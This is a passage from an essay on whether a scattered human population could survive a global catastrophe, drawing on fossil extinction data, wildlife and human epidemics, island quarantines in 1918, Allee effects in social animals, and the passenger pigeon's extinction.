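| Travel | Passengers can carry an infection to another continent within a day | Reduce it greatly, though perhaps not at once |
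| Shared technology | One fault or attack can disable the same systems in many countries | Shut down most networks, but leave weapons and reactors behind |
| Climate | A large change in sunlight or temperature affects harvests across the world | Leave it intact |

How quickly travel would stop is uncertain. Rodriguez thinks some survivors could keep vehicles running for five to ten years on leftover fuel, but a commenter on her post says petrol spoils after three to six months. The difference matters if a slow or persistent pathogen is still spreading.

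Losing the links between groups gives limited protection because the links are all still in place when the catastrophe begins. A pathogen can travel along today's air routes before anyone grounds the aircraft. Losing a link can also harm many groups at once. If fertiliser and fuel stop arriving everywhere in the same month, farms on different continents fail together because they depended on the same trade. The kind of independence Rodriguez describes would begin only after this stage, and it would protect the survivors from later local disasters.

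Climate would still affect them all at once, though not equally. Rodriguez cites models of a war between the United States and Russia in which temperatures fall by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere and by 5 to 10°C in the Southern. Farming might remain possible in Australia, New Zealand and parts of South America and central Africa. A commenter on her post adds that some cool-weather crops could probably grow in the tropics during a nuclear winter, but that farmers mostly plant them far from there. Someone would have to carry the seed thousands of kilometres, and a collapse would have cut off that kind of long-distance contact.

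## Whether widespread species die out less often

Palaeontologists can test Premise 2 directly, because fossils let them estimate how far extinct animals had spread and how long they lasted. Most of the evidence comes from shelled sea-floor animals, which fossilise well. Researchers usually count genera, which are groups of closely related species, and a genus dies out only when its last species does.

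### Range and abundance over 500 million years

Genera with wide ranges have usually lasted longer. In *The effect of geographic range on extinction risk*, Payne and Finnegan (2007) analysed a global database of bottom-dwelling marine invertebrates covering about 500 million years, using logistic regression to estimate how a genus's odds of survival changed with the size of its range. For most of that time, wide-ranging genera were significantly more likely to survive, even after they allowed for each genus's abundance and number of species.

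*Marine extinction risk shaped by trait–environment interactions over 500 million years* gives a rough estimate of how much a wide range helps, based on earlier studies of fossil bivalves (clams and their relatives) and gastropods (snails). On average, the odds of surviving an extinction were three times as high for wide-ranging groups as for narrow-ranging ones. If a narrow-ranging group had a 50% chance of surviving, a wide-ranging one would have a 75% chance. A species counted as wide-ranging if it spanned more than 500 kilometres, and a genus if it spanned more than 2,500. Humans easily exceed both thresholds, since some people live almost 20,000 kilometres apart, about the greatest distance possible on Earth.

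Abundance seems to matter much less than range. Harnik, Simpson and Payne (2012), in *Long-term differences in extinction risk among the seven forms of rarity*, distinguished between ways of being rare. For example, erect-crested penguins are plentiful where they live but are found only on remote islands off New Zealand, while false killer whales are scarce but live in oceans worldwide. Across 500 million years of marine fossils, a small range was the main predictor of extinction, followed by tolerance of few habitats, and local abundance had little effect.

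The data covered about 6,500 genera, according to the press release *Fossil study helps pinpoint extinction risks for ocean animals* (2012). Genera with both a small range and few habitats were six times as likely to die out as common ones. Harnik explained in the release that environmental changes seldom affect every area equally, so some populations survive, which is similar to the argument for Premise 2. The weak effect of abundance agrees with what Trubovitz and colleagues found for plankton.

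However, local abundance, the number of animals in one place, is a poor guide to the total population. A genus spread over ten times the area will often have many more members, so some of the protection that seems to come from a wide range may come from a large population.

A wide range may also be a sign that a species tolerates varied conditions. Heim and Peters (2011), in *Regional Environmental Breadth Predicts Geographic Range and Longevity in Fossil Marine Genera*, found that genera living in many kinds of environment within one region also tended to have wide ranges and to last a long time. Such animals would probably outlive their less tolerant relatives even if they lived in only one sea. The University of Oxford (2024) describes a later study in which range was again the strongest predictor of extinction risk, but species that had a small range and tolerated few temperatures were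 at greater risk than species with only one of these traits.

People are an unusual case because they can live in both the Arctic and the Sahara with much the same bodies. They tolerate such different climates by using clothing, shelter and farming, and after a catastrophe they would be able to do so only to the extent that survivors still had the skills and materials.

### Why the advantage shrinks in mass extinctions

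Five times in the past 500 million years, a large share of marine genera disappeared within a geologically short time. These mass extinctions are more like the catastrophes that worry people than ordinary times are, and a wide geographic range gave less protection during them. Payne, Al Aswad and colleagues (2023) reviewed the research in *Selectivity of mass extinctions* and concluded that wide-ranging groups survived better in at least some of the five, but by a much smaller margin than usual.

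Payne and Finnegan's explanation is that a worldwide disturbance, the shared cause in the earlier formula, affects animals with similar bodies and needs everywhere at once. If the oceans become too warm and too low in oxygen for a certain kind of clam, having relatives in another ocean does not help it.

The most detailed comparison is by Monarrez, Heim and Payne (2023), in *Reduced strength and increased variability of extinction selectivity during mass extinctions*. They measured the range of 6,562 genera from five classes of sea-floor animals as the greatest distance between a genus's fossils in each time interval. A genus can be missing from the rocks of one interval and reappear later, so they estimated survival with a method biologists use for tagged animals, which allows for individuals that are alive but unseen.

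In ordinary times, a narrow range strongly increased the risk of extinction in all five classes. In mass extinctions, the effect was weaker among bivalves and gastropods and no longer statistically significant among trilobites and two classes of brachiopods (shellfish that look like clams but are not closely related to them). The evidence that the advantage of a wide range vanished in those three classes is limited, because the best-supported statistical model for each used the same range effect at all times, and only five mass-extinction intervals were compared with 81 ordinary ones.

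A wide range helped bivalves survive the end-Cretaceous extinction 66 million years ago, which followed an asteroid impact and also killed the large dinosaurs. In *Extinction and the Spatial Dynamics of Biodiversity*, Jablonski counted how many of the world's 16 marine provinces each of 289 bivalve genera had occupied before the extinction. Of the genera found in only one or two provinces, 70% died out, compared with 20% of those found in eight or more. A 20% loss is still heavy. Jablonski compares it to losing a fifth of the most widespread genera in the sea today, which include mussels and scallops. Unlike range, local abundance did not predict which marine invertebrates survived.

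Foster, Allen and colleagues reached a different result for the same event in *How predictable are mass extinction events?* (2023). They trained a machine-learning model to use nine characteristics of genera, including geographic range, to predict which ones died out. Range and the number of species in a genus were the best predictors in most intervals, but neither had a strong influence in the end-Permian, end-Triassic or end-Cretaceous extinctions.

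Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in method. Jablonski looked only at bivalves, while Foster and colleagues combined many kinds of animal. They also measured range by the number of tectonic plates a genus occupied, and left out genera with fewer than three fossil finds. Many of those genera were probably narrow-ranging, so leaving them out would make range look less important than it was.

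Jablonski also found that in the end-Cretaceous extinction, a genus was no more likely to survive if its individual species were widespread. Survival depended instead on how far the genus as a whole had spread, and genera with many local species in different places apparently did as well as those with a few widespread species. Some of the protection may therefore have come from differences among the species. Humanity is one species, so it has less of this variety however far it has spread, which makes the record harder to apply to people.

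The damage in the end-Cretaceous extinction was uneven, which is some comfort. Payne and colleagues note that sea urchins suffered significantly more extinctions near the asteroid's impact site, and that the aftermath resembled the expected consequences of a global nuclear war. But *Climate change is an important predictor of extinction risk on macroevolutionary timescales*, the study that the University of Oxford described, suggests that even groups with a good record of survival may die out if the climate changes enough.

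### Diseases that cross a whole range

Infectious disease threatens scattered groups differently because it can spread between them. The most destructive example in wildlife is *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, or Bd, a chytrid fungus that attacks the skin of frogs and other amphibians. It probably came from East Asia and reached other continents during the past century, mainly through the international trade in amphibians, according to *Chytridiomycosis Outbreak in a Chilean Giant Frog (Calyptocephalella gayi) Captive Breeding Program*. Researchers have found it in 93 of the 134 countries surveyed and in more than half of the 2,525 amphibian species tested, as *Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus* reports.

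The usual estimate of the damage comes from a 2019 assessment in *Science* led by the ecologist Ben Scheele. His team concluded that Bd had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species and the presumed extinction of 90 of them. In 2020, a group led by Max Lambert argued in the same journal that the data and methods behind the 501 declines were deficient, and that nobody yet knows how many species the disease has affected. Scheele's team replied that the critics viewed the evidence too narrowly, and stood by the figures.

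The exact count is hard to establish, partly because many of the declines happened before anyone had identified the fungus, Bd, so researchers had to reconstruct the cause afterwards. The count matters little for Premise 2, because nobody in the dispute denies that Bd has spread around the world or that it can devastate a species.

The mountain chicken, a large frog, survives in the wild only on the Caribbean islands of Dominica and Montserrat. According to *Dynamics and genetics of a disease-driven species decline to near extinction*, a fungus killed more than 85% of the frogs on Dominica in under 18 months and nearly all of those on Montserrat. The two populations did not face independent risks, because the same fungus reached both islands.

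But the mountain chicken has a tiny range, and Scheele's team found that the disease did the most harm to species with small ranges. So Bd shows that an infection can reach every continent where its hosts live, but it is weaker evidence that one can wipe out a species that was widespread to begin with.

The American chestnut was very numerous and grew across much of eastern North America until an Asian fungus arrived on imported trees. New York botanists noticed the blight in 1904, and within about half a century it had killed roughly three to four billion trees. Neither the number of trees nor the distance between forests stopped it from reaching almost all of the natural range. Some chestnuts planted far outside that range stayed healthy for decades.

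The chestnut has survived largely because it can regrow, which people cannot do. The fungus kills the trunk but usually leaves the roots alive, and the roots send up new shoots, most of which catch the blight before they are old enough to produce many seeds. If the blight had killed the roots too, the chestnut's range and numbers would probably not have saved it in the wild.

### When a disease can kill its last host

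A disease seldom wipes out a species by itself, and the standard explanation is that hosts become too sparse to sustain it. Epidemiologists measure spread by *R*₀, the number of others that one infected individual infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak grows if *R*₀ is above 1 and fades if it is below. In the simplest models, *R*₀ is proportional to population density. Suppose each infected animal infects four others at the normal density. Once the disease has killed more than three-quarters of the population, each infects fewer than one, and the disease dies out while some hosts are still alive.

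A pathogen that killed most of humanity would have far fewer people left to infect, which is encouraging for the survivors. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness*, an article about a contagious cancer in Tasmanian devils, offers some evidence from nature. It reports no known case in which a pathogen that infects only one species had driven that species to extinction. Diseases have helped drive species extinct, but usually when another host kept the infection going.

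A reservoir is a host that can carry a pathogen without dying, so the infection stays common even when the vulnerable species becomes rare. *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* gives the example of the fungus Bd, which tadpoles and more tolerant amphibians continue to produce while adults of vulnerable species die. Chestnut blight also survives on oaks. People share some infections with other animals, including influenza viruses that circulate in wild birds, although a virus adapted to birds might not spread well among people.

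A pathogen can also outlast its victims if it survives outside the body. Bd often spreads between frogs through water, so a frog can catch it without meeting an infected animal. If a human pathogen survived this way, an abandoned settlement would be dangerous to enter long after its inhabitants had died.

Another exception arises if transmission does not depend on density. *The shape of the contact–density function matters when modelling parasite transmission* uses sexually transmitted infections to explain the difference. An animal may have about the same number of mates in a sparse population as in a dense one, so *R*₀ stays the same as the population shrinks. In the example above, each infected animal would still infect four others after three-quarters of the population had died. In such a model, no density is low enough to stop the disease, and one that was always fatal could spread until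 no host remained. This is the worry about the Tasmanian devil, because devils pass on the cancer by biting, and they bite each other most during mating.

People may be closer to this exception than most discussions of extinction assume. According to *Pathogens, Social Networks, and the Paradox of Transmission Scaling*, blood tests for a range of human infections fit, to varying degrees, an *R*₀ that does not change with community size. That seems plausible, since people in a village also live in families, share meals and care for the sick. After a catastrophe, survivors would probably gather in groups, so a low average density across the country would give people within any one group little protection from infection.

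Isolation between groups would protect one group from another. If nobody travels between two valleys, an infection that spreads only from person to person cannot cross between them, even if people within each valley have many contacts. To cause extinction, such an infection would have to kill everyone in each place it reached, and travellers would have to carry it to every place unless an attacker kept releasing it. An infection with an animal reservoir could cross without a human traveller, so even complete isolation from other people might not stop it.

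### Places that kept out influenza in 1918

The influenza pandemic of 1918–19 tested whether distance and quarantine can keep out a fast-spreading infection. Most countries that tried to quarantine ships failed to keep the virus out. *Back to the Future*, a review of the pandemic's lessons, gives two reasons: some governments acted after the virus had arrived, and elsewhere infected passengers came ashore before they had symptoms.

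Where quarantine worked, the benefit could be very large. The US governor of American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine in 1918 and kept the influenza pandemic out. Neighbouring Western Samoa lost 19% to 22% of its population, according to *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories*. The two territories were similarly remote, so the difference came mainly from what their governments did.

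*Quarantine for pandemic influenza control at the borders of small island nations* lists other successful quarantines, including those in parts of Iceland and on Yerba Buena, an island just off San Francisco. San Francisco was a large infected city, so Yerba Buena's success again suggests that controlling who arrives can matter more than distance.

Australia's quarantine took a lot of work. *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures* describes how officials detained any ship that had had a case on board. They also held ships from New Zealand and South Africa for seven days even if everyone seemed well, took passengers' temperatures at least once a day and sent anyone with a fever to an isolation hospital. Slow travel helped, because an outbreak on a ship had often ended before the ship reached port. The quarantine held until December 1918, long enough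 for Australia to miss the worst of the pandemic.

Very few places escaped the 1918 influenza pandemic altogether. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* identifies only one area in the South Pacific where the virus was not reported to have arrived between 1918 and 1922, the remote Lau and Yasawa Islands of Fiji. Four Pacific territories kept the virus out for a time with strict quarantine, but all four had infections after they lifted the quarantine.

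Delay alone helped against influenza, and the places that the virus reached late seem to have suffered less. If a pathogen stayed just as deadly over time, a refuge would have to remain closed until the pathogen had disappeared everywhere else or someone had found a vaccine or treatment. The successes of 1918 therefore support Premise 2 only in combination with Premise 4.

### Islands as refuges

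Some researchers have proposed choosing islands in advance as refuges where humanity could survive an extreme pandemic. In 2020 Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared 20 island states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders, scoring each on nine measures of its location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, followed closely by New Zealand and then Iceland, with the other states well behind. Boyd and Wilson presented the ranking as a demonstration of the method and noted that it did not assess whether a country could close its borders before a threat arrived.

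Covid-19 gave some support to the idea that islands could serve as refuges in a pandemic. According to *No Place to Hide?*, a review of how regions might withstand global catastrophes, islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194.3 elsewhere, even though they were generally less prepared for health emergencies. But reducing deaths is much easier than keeping a virus out completely, which a refuge would have to do to survive a pathogen that killed everyone it infected.

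Air travel has made it harder for islands to keep a pandemic out than it was in 1918. By 2009, commercial airlines could reach every Pacific island country and territory except Tokelau and Pitcairn. *Small islands and pandemic influenza* modelled cuts in traveller numbers and found that relatively few islands could avoid an influenza pandemic by this alone. Most would also need screening and quarantine for the people who still came.

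The people in a refuge also have to feed themselves while it is closed. *No Place to Hide?* warns that societies that import essentials such as food and energy are probably vulnerable, while subsistence farmers and small remote communities may cope better. But such communities can be very small. Pitcairn, one of the most isolated inhabited places on Earth, has fewer than 40 residents. About half were over 60 in 2023 (Griffiths, Walters and Casey, 2024, *COVID-19 preparedness and response in the Pitcairn Islands*). Pitcairn might escape a pandemic that reached everywhere else, but its residents would have little chance of repopulating the world.

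Larger islands have more people and farmland, but also more trade to lose by closing their borders. *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats* estimates when a closure would be worth the cost, and finds that it would be under some plausible conditions. The pandemic has to be more severe to justify a long closure, or one that stops imports and exports. Governments would have to decide early, probably before they knew how deadly the disease was. The analysis also assumes that closing the borders has some chance of working.

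## The Allee effect, in which small populations shrink because they are small

According to Premise 3, the survivors of a catastrophe would persist and multiply even if there were few of them. The simplest models of population growth support this. Animals in a sparse population face less competition for food and space, so each tends to leave more offspring, and a population that falls far below its usual size grows back quickly. In Lande's model, scarcity neither raises nor lowers the number of offspring each animal tends to leave.

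In the 1930s the American zoologist Warder Clyde Allee collected evidence that animals can do worse when there are few of them. Goldfish survived better when there were more of them in a tank, and fish withstood poisoned water better if other fish had already lived in it, because the earlier fish's secretions had changed the water. Allee also analysed other researchers' experiments on flour beetles, which multiplied fastest at an intermediate density. Adult beetles eat eggs as they move through the flour, so more eggs are lost when beetles are crowded, but when beetles are scarce, females mate less often, lay fewer eggs and have a smaller share of fertile ones.

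An Allee effect is any fall in individuals' survival or reproduction as their population becomes smaller or sparser. If humans are subject to a severe one, a catastrophe could leave survivors so few or so scattered that their population would eventually die out.

### From one handicap to a shrinking population

In a component Allee effect, one part of individuals' success, such as litter size or the survival of young, falls as the population shrinks. In a demographic Allee effect, the population's overall growth rate per individual falls as the population shrinks. A demographic effect always results from at least one component effect, but other parts of individuals' success may improve enough as numbers fall to keep a component effect from producing a demographic one.

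Suppose that in a large herd of wild cattle, every 100 cows bear 40 calves a year and 60% of the calves survive, which adds 24 animals. In a smaller herd, only half the calves survive because fewer adults guard them, but better grazing lets every 100 cows bear 50. That adds 25 animals, so the small herd grows slightly faster despite the component effect.

Compensation can also be partial. *Limited evidence for the demographic Allee effect from numerous species across taxa* (Gregory, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of the foxes of California's Channel Islands. Adult foxes survived less well in small populations, where fewer animals shared the danger from predators. But they also faced less competition, so they had larger litters and more of their young survived. Small populations grew more slowly but did not shrink.

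A demographic Allee effect is weak if growth slows in small populations but stays positive, as it did with the foxes. It is strong if growth becomes negative below some population size or density, which ecologists call the Allee threshold. A population below the threshold shrinks on average, and its decline steepens as it gets smaller. A strong effect therefore contradicts Premise 3 for any population below the threshold. A weak effect is compatible with the premise, though it would keep the survivors few, and so vulnerable to bad luck, for longer.

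### Why small numbers can be a handicap

Ecologists most often attribute the Allee effect to difficulty in finding a mate. *Dangerously few liaisons* (Gascoigne, Berec and colleagues, 2009) uses "mate-finding" broadly enough to include pollination. Cordgrass, for example, receives too little pollen at the sparse leading edge of an invasion but enough in established stands.

Many animals also depend on one another for defence, food and help with their young. *Allee effects in social species* (Angulo, Luque and colleagues, 2018) gives examples from several mammals. African red colobus monkeys defend themselves successfully more often in larger groups with more males. Greater spear-nosed bats call to group members to coordinate the search for food. Meerkat litters are more likely to die in small groups, because foraging and babysitting are a greater burden on each adult when fewer share the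 work.

An experiment on wasps suggests that the care of young can fail even when the food supply holds up. In *Allee effects in an invasive social wasp*, Melo, Masciocchi and Corley (2023) removed up to about 80% of the workers from nests in Argentina and counted the new queens each nest later produced. In seven nests, the number of workers coming and going fell below 56% of its earlier level, and none of these nests produced a queen. The nests that lost fewer workers produced enough queens to bring the average for all treated nests to about 21, the same as for untreated nests. This pattern looks more like a threshold than a gradual decline. The removals had no significant effect on the amount of protein food that workers brought home, so the shortage of labour was probably inside the nest.

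Predators can produce an Allee effect even in animals that do not cooperate. If predators eat 50 deer a year however many there are, they take 5% of a herd of 1,000 but half of a herd of 100. They can keep eating that many if they live mainly on other food, because they do not go hungry when deer become rare. *Safety in numbers* (Gregory and Courchamp, 2010) discusses an experiment by Kramer and Drake in which predators caused an Allee effect in their prey and drove them to extinction. Human hunters can do the same if buyers pay more for a species as it becomes rarer, since the higher price covers the cost of tracking down the last few animals.

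Colonial species, which breed in dense groups, may depend on several of these mechanisms at once.

### The arithmetic of isolated groups

A simple formula describes growth with a strong Allee effect:

*g*(*N*) = *r* × (1 − *N*/*K*) × (1 − *A*/*N*)

Here *N* is the number of people in contact with one another, and *g*(*N*) is their growth rate per person per year. The rate at which they would grow if they were neither too many nor too few is *r*. As before, *K* is the largest number their land can support, and *A* is the Allee threshold. The factor 1 − *N*/*K* reduces growth as the land fills up. The factor 1 − *A*/*N* is close to 1 when *N* is much larger than *A*, zero when the two are equal, and negative when *N* is smaller. If *A* is zero, the formula describes growth with no Allee effect.

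Suppose, for illustration, that *r* is 2% a year, *A* is 100 and *K* is 100,000. These numbers are not estimates for people.

| People in contact | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 | −6.0% |
| 50 | −2.0% |
| 80 | −0.5% |
| 100 | 0 |
| 160 | 0.7% |
| 400 | 1.5% |
| 8,000 | 1.8% |
| 50,000 | 1.0% |

If a catastrophe leaves 8,000 survivors who are all in contact, they grow by 2% × 0.92 × 0.9875, or about 1.8% a year. If the same 8,000 live in 100 isolated groups of 80, each group's growth is 2% × 0.9992 × (−0.25), a decline of about 0.5% a year. (Giving each group land for only 1,000 people, its share of the total, barely changes the result.)

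The decline also steepens as each isolated group shrinks, so by the formula all 100 groups are gone in about 80 years. If the decline stayed at 0.5% a year, a group of 80 would last almost 900 years. The connected population would have grown to about 30,000 by the time the isolated groups were gone.

The total number of survivors can therefore be a poor guide to their prospects. In this example, the outcome depends on how many of them can marry, trade and work together. Merging the groups in pairs would save them, because a group of 160 grows by about 0.7% a year.

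This complicates the case for Premise 2, because extra settlements add very little safety when all of them are below the threshold, even if their fates are independent.

The formula leaves out chance, which matters most near the threshold. A group of 110 could fall below 100 after one bad winter, and a group of 90 could begin to grow after a few lucky years. The formula also treats *A* as a fixed number of people, although density matters more for some mechanisms. Eight thousand people scattered over a continent may be unable to find one another, and the formula does not apply to them as a single population.

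### How often ecologists find the effect

Component Allee effects are well documented. By 2009, biologists had conclusive evidence of Allee effects in natural populations of 59 animal species, but for most populations they had no evidence of a threshold. *Demographic and Component Allee Effects in Southern Lake Superior Gray Wolves* (Stenglein and Van Deelen, 2016) cites a review of 20 studies of mammals. Eight of the studies looked only at component effects, five could not confirm any Allee effect, and only seven examined demographic effects.

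Gregory and colleagues looked for demographic effects in yearly counts of 1,198 populations, each of a different species. They compared five models of each population's growth. In one, numbers drifted at random. In another, the population grew at a steady average rate, and in a third its growth slowed as it became crowded. The last two models added an Allee threshold to steady growth and to growth limited by crowding. (The crowded version with a threshold is the formula above.)

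A model with a threshold had the most statistical support for only 13 populations, or 1.1%. But the best model often led by a narrow margin, so the researchers also divided the support for each population among all five models. On average, the models with a threshold received 12% of the support and the same models without one received 56%. Gregory and colleagues take the 12% to mean that Allee effects might influence growth in more than one in ten natural populations. When they added a model of a weak Allee effect, the number of populations best described by an Allee model rose from 13 to 22, which is still under 2%.

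Earlier searches had similar results. According to Gregory and colleagues, one found an Allee effect in 2.3% of 128 fish stocks and another in 0.2% of 3,269 series of population counts.

Such searches probably miss cases. A population seldom stays near an Allee threshold for long. Above the threshold it grows, and below it the population may disappear before anyone has counted it for enough years. Counting errors can also hide the effect. Suppose a population is steady at 100, but observers count 80 one year and 100 the next. The population seems to have grown fast when it was small, which is the opposite of an Allee effect. If they count 120 and then 100, it seems to have shrunk because it was crowded.

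The method also did not find Allee effects where other researchers had reported them. The database included gypsy moths, Atlantic cod and African wild dogs, but an Allee model was not the best model for any of them. In *The elusive Allee effect*, Bradshaw argues that the few cases the team found are probably a vast underestimate, because many problems with such data make populations appear to grow faster when they are small.

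However, some of the 13 cases may be false. When Gregory and colleagues added random counting errors to the data, an Allee model was typically no longer the best supported for about half of the 13. Accounting for the local climate also removed some cases. A popular explanation for why so few Allee effects are found is that ecologists lack counts from populations at their lowest, but the team found little support for it. The 13 populations had not fallen especially low, as their smallest count was typically 24% of their largest, compared with 13% for the other populations.

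These results do not justify assuming that every small population has a threshold. They are also only weak evidence that thresholds are rare, because a population that fell below one would probably have left too few counts to study. How much a species' members depend on one another and how its groups are connected are better guides for Premise 3.

### Wild dogs, whose packs die out while the population survives

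African wild dogs depend heavily on one another. Usually only one pair in a pack breeds, while the other adults hunt with them and help feed and guard the pups. For *Do social groups prevent Allee effect related extinctions?* (2013), Angulo, Rasmussen and colleagues followed 20 packs in and around Hwange National Park in Zimbabwe between 1989 and 2002.

Small packs had smaller litters, and fewer of their pups survived. Dogs that left a small pack to found a new one were also less likely to survive than those that left a large pack. But pack size did not measurably affect the survival of dogs over a year old that stayed in their pack. Packs of at least four dogs tended to grow, and packs of about ten grew fastest. On the fitted line, a pack averaging four dogs lasted about 27 months, and one averaging ten lasted about 50.

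Sixteen of the 20 packs died out and two broke up. Yet the population survived, even after falling to seven adults and yearlings, and its growth rate showed no sign of dropping when there were few dogs. The Allee effect was apparently strong within packs but absent in the population as a whole.

The researchers' explanation is that a dog's success depends on the size of its pack, and that when the population was small, there were fewer packs but they were no smaller. At most times some packs were large enough to thrive, and their young could leave and found new packs in empty territories. Large packs also tended to avoid small packs instead of harassing them.

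The evidence that the population had no Allee effect is not strong, because it comes from only 12 yearly growth rates. Some males travelled as far as 570 kilometres from home, so dogs from outside the study area may have helped replace the packs that died out. Angulo and colleagues noted in a 2018 review that wild dogs in a South African population were more likely to find suitable mates when there were more packs. This is a component Allee effect in the population, and thriving packs cannot offset it if there are too few of them.

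The same review includes a simulation of how living in groups might protect a population. Every simulated group had an Allee threshold. The simulation varied how much the groups differed in size and whether they competed, cooperated or left each other alone. The population as a whole also had a threshold in every version, so living in groups did not remove the danger. That threshold was lowest when group sizes varied widely and the groups cooperated, and highest when the groups were similar in size and competed.

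The earlier formula gives an idea of why variation in group size helps. If the 8,000 survivors lived in 100 groups of 80, every group would be below the threshold and would shrink. If they lived in 50 groups of 80 and 10 groups of 400, the small groups would still shrink, but the large ones would grow by about 1.5% a year and could resettle the land that the others left.

Relations between groups vary widely among animal species. In places where people have introduced Argentine ants, ants from different nests cooperate and move freely between nests, so each colony may gain from having more neighbours. Meerkat groups compete for territory, and more neighbours can harm them, especially the smallest groups. Wild dogs fall between these two cases because their packs mostly avoid one another.

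### Wolves that could not find mates

The grey wolf population south of Lake Superior does seem to have had a threshold as a whole. Wolves from Minnesota began to resettle northern Wisconsin in the mid-1970s and later spread into the upper peninsula of Michigan. Stenglein and Van Deelen estimated from yearly counts between 1980 and 2011 that the population tended to shrink when it had fewer than about 20 wolves in four or five packs. It reached that size in the second half of the 1980s. Growth per wolf peaked in the mid-1990s, when there were about 135 wolves, and by 2011 there were more than 1,500.

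The wolves seem to have had trouble finding mates before 1995, when about 10% of them lived alone, compared with 4% in the years that followed. However, lone wolves may have been easier to overlook in some years than in others. A shortage of food or territory probably did not limit the population, since the region later supported far more wolves. Packs also had as many pups in the early years as afterwards.

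Stenglein and Van Deelen tested this idea by simulating wolves leaving home and looking for mates. They varied how far the wolves travelled and how far away they could detect a mate, and ran each of the 15 combinations 100 times. When wolves could search only as far as the next territory and travelled 100 kilometres on average, 26 of the 100 populations failed to establish themselves and another 63 had a strong Allee effect. When wolves could search at least two territories away, no population failed, though some still grew slowly at first.

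Travelling far was harmful in the simulation because it scattered the wolves over empty country. A wolf that leaves its pack no longer benefits from the pack's size, and its chance of breeding depends on how many unattached wolves are within reach. This is probably why packs did not protect this population. *Population dynamics of a communally rearing mammal* (Ebensperger, Lima and colleagues, 2025) also reports Allee effects in a population but not in its groups, so the wild dogs' pattern is not universal among social mammals.

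The wolf population plausibly had a threshold, but this is not certain. With only a few packs to count, missing one pack in one year and finding it the next would look like a decline followed by a burst of growth. Chance in births and deaths could produce a similar pattern. The simulation shows that trouble finding mates could have caused the slow start, but nobody has measured how far away a wolf can detect a mate.

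If the estimate is right, the wolves spent most of their first decade at or below the threshold. Stenglein and Van Deelen think the population was as likely to die out as to succeed. Immigrants from Minnesota or Ontario may have saved it. After a worldwide catastrophe, a group of people below its threshold could be rescued in the same way only if a larger group had survived within reach.

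## Colonial animals that fell from huge numbers, and some that recovered

Those wolves and wild dogs were never numerous where ecologists counted them. The passenger pigeon of eastern North America, by contrast, numbered between three and five billion in the nineteenth century, roughly as many as there were people in the world between 1960 and the late 1980s. By the end of 1914 there were none. This is good evidence that billions of animals can vanish within decades. The evidence that the last pigeons died out because there were too few of them is much weaker, although writers often treat the species as proof that colonial animals cannot live at low numbers.

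### The fall of the passenger pigeon

Passenger pigeons fed on beechnuts, acorns and other tree nuts. The trees produce many nuts in some years and almost none in others, so the birds wandered. Each spring, many of them nested together wherever the previous autumn's crop had been good. Stanton (2014), in *Present-day risk assessment would have predicted the extinction of the passenger pigeon*, describes a nesting in 1871 that observers reported from all over Wisconsin. Some pairs and small colonies nested separately, but nobody knows how many.

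Native Americans and settlers had long hunted the pigeons for food. In the middle of the century, the telegraph and the railways turned this into a national trade. Professional hunters could quickly learn of a nesting by telegraph, travel there by train, and ship the dead birds to city markets. They also caught live pigeons for shooting contests. Much of the catch spoiled before shipping or lay uncollected on the forest floor. Hunting often made the surviving birds abandon their nests, so a colony could lose most of its young as well as the adults killed.

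The passenger pigeon's numbers fell slowly until about 1870 and then very fast for the next 20 years. Several states passed protection laws in the 1870s and 1880s, but hunters largely ignored them. The pigeon had probably disappeared from the wild by about 1900, and a decade later nobody could claim the cash rewards offered for evidence of a wild bird. The last captive bird, Martha, died at the Cincinnati Zoo on 1 September 1914.

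### Was the population naturally unstable?

One explanation is that the pigeon's numbers had always risen and fallen steeply, and that hunting coincided with a fall. The genetic evidence for this is the pigeon's low effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variation as fast as the real one. Hung, Shaner and colleagues (2014) estimated in *Drastic population fluctuations explain the rapid extinction of the passenger pigeon* that its effective size over the past million years was only about one ten-thousandth of its nineteenth-century head count. That ratio is a thousand times lower than usual.

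Repeated crashes could produce such a low ratio, because a population loses variation quickly when it is small and regains it very slowly. If there were four billion pigeons in nine generations out of ten and 40,000 in the tenth, the average would be 3.6 billion. But the effective size, roughly the harmonic mean, would be about 400,000, or one ten-thousandth of four billion. Hung and colleagues also estimated how many pigeons the acorn crop could have fed over the past 21,000 years, and found that the number varied greatly from year to year. They suggest that these natural lows combined with hunting to destroy the species.

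Murray, Soares and colleagues (2017), in *Natural selection shaped the rise and fall of passenger pigeon genomic diversity*, found the same low diversity but attributed it to natural selection. When a useful mutation spreads through a species, the DNA next to it spreads too and displaces other versions. Natural selection works more efficiently in large populations, so a very large one can lose a lot of variation this way without crashing. From the mitochondrial DNA of 41 pigeons, they estimated an effective population size of 13 million, with a range of 2 to 58 million, and found it had been stable for 20,000 years.

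The selection account seriously weakens the genetic case for booms and busts, because it explains low diversity without them. It does not rule them out, since estimates of this kind average over many generations and could easily miss a crash that lasted a few years. Wide swings would also be unsurprising in such a bird, because populations of colonial birds generally fluctuate more than those of other birds, according to *Colonial, more widely distributed and less abundant bird species*.

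Both accounts pose a problem for Premise 1. If the pigeon's numbers swung wildly, a count of several billion in a good period was weak evidence that the species was safe. If they were stable, a species that had been abundant for 20,000 years disappeared within about half a century of commercial hunting.

### Hunting and lost forest

Most analyses since 1914 have attributed the passenger pigeon's extinction to hunting and the disturbance of nesting colonies. In 1992 the ecologist Enrique Bucher objected that professional hunting should have eased as the pigeons became scarce and their colonies harder to find, and he proposed the loss of forest as the main cause. His objection is economically sound. As *Rarity Value and Species Extinction* explains, hunting usually becomes unprofitable before the last animals die, because scarce animals cost more to find, and the species may then recover.

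Stanton compared the explanations by simulating the pigeon's history from 1800 to 1900. She built 6,000 models and ran each 1,000 times. They differed in how fast the birds could breed, how widely their numbers swung, how often nestings failed and whether forest was cleared. In the models with commercial hunting, which began in 1845, the maximum catch was between 2 and 10 million birds a year. The catch shrank as the birds became scarce, so the models allowed for Bucher's objection.

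The population fell to 1,000 females in only 467 of the 6,000 models, all of which included commercial hunting. Even in these models, fewer than 5% of the runs ended in extinction before 1900. When extinction occurred, the average date was 1892.

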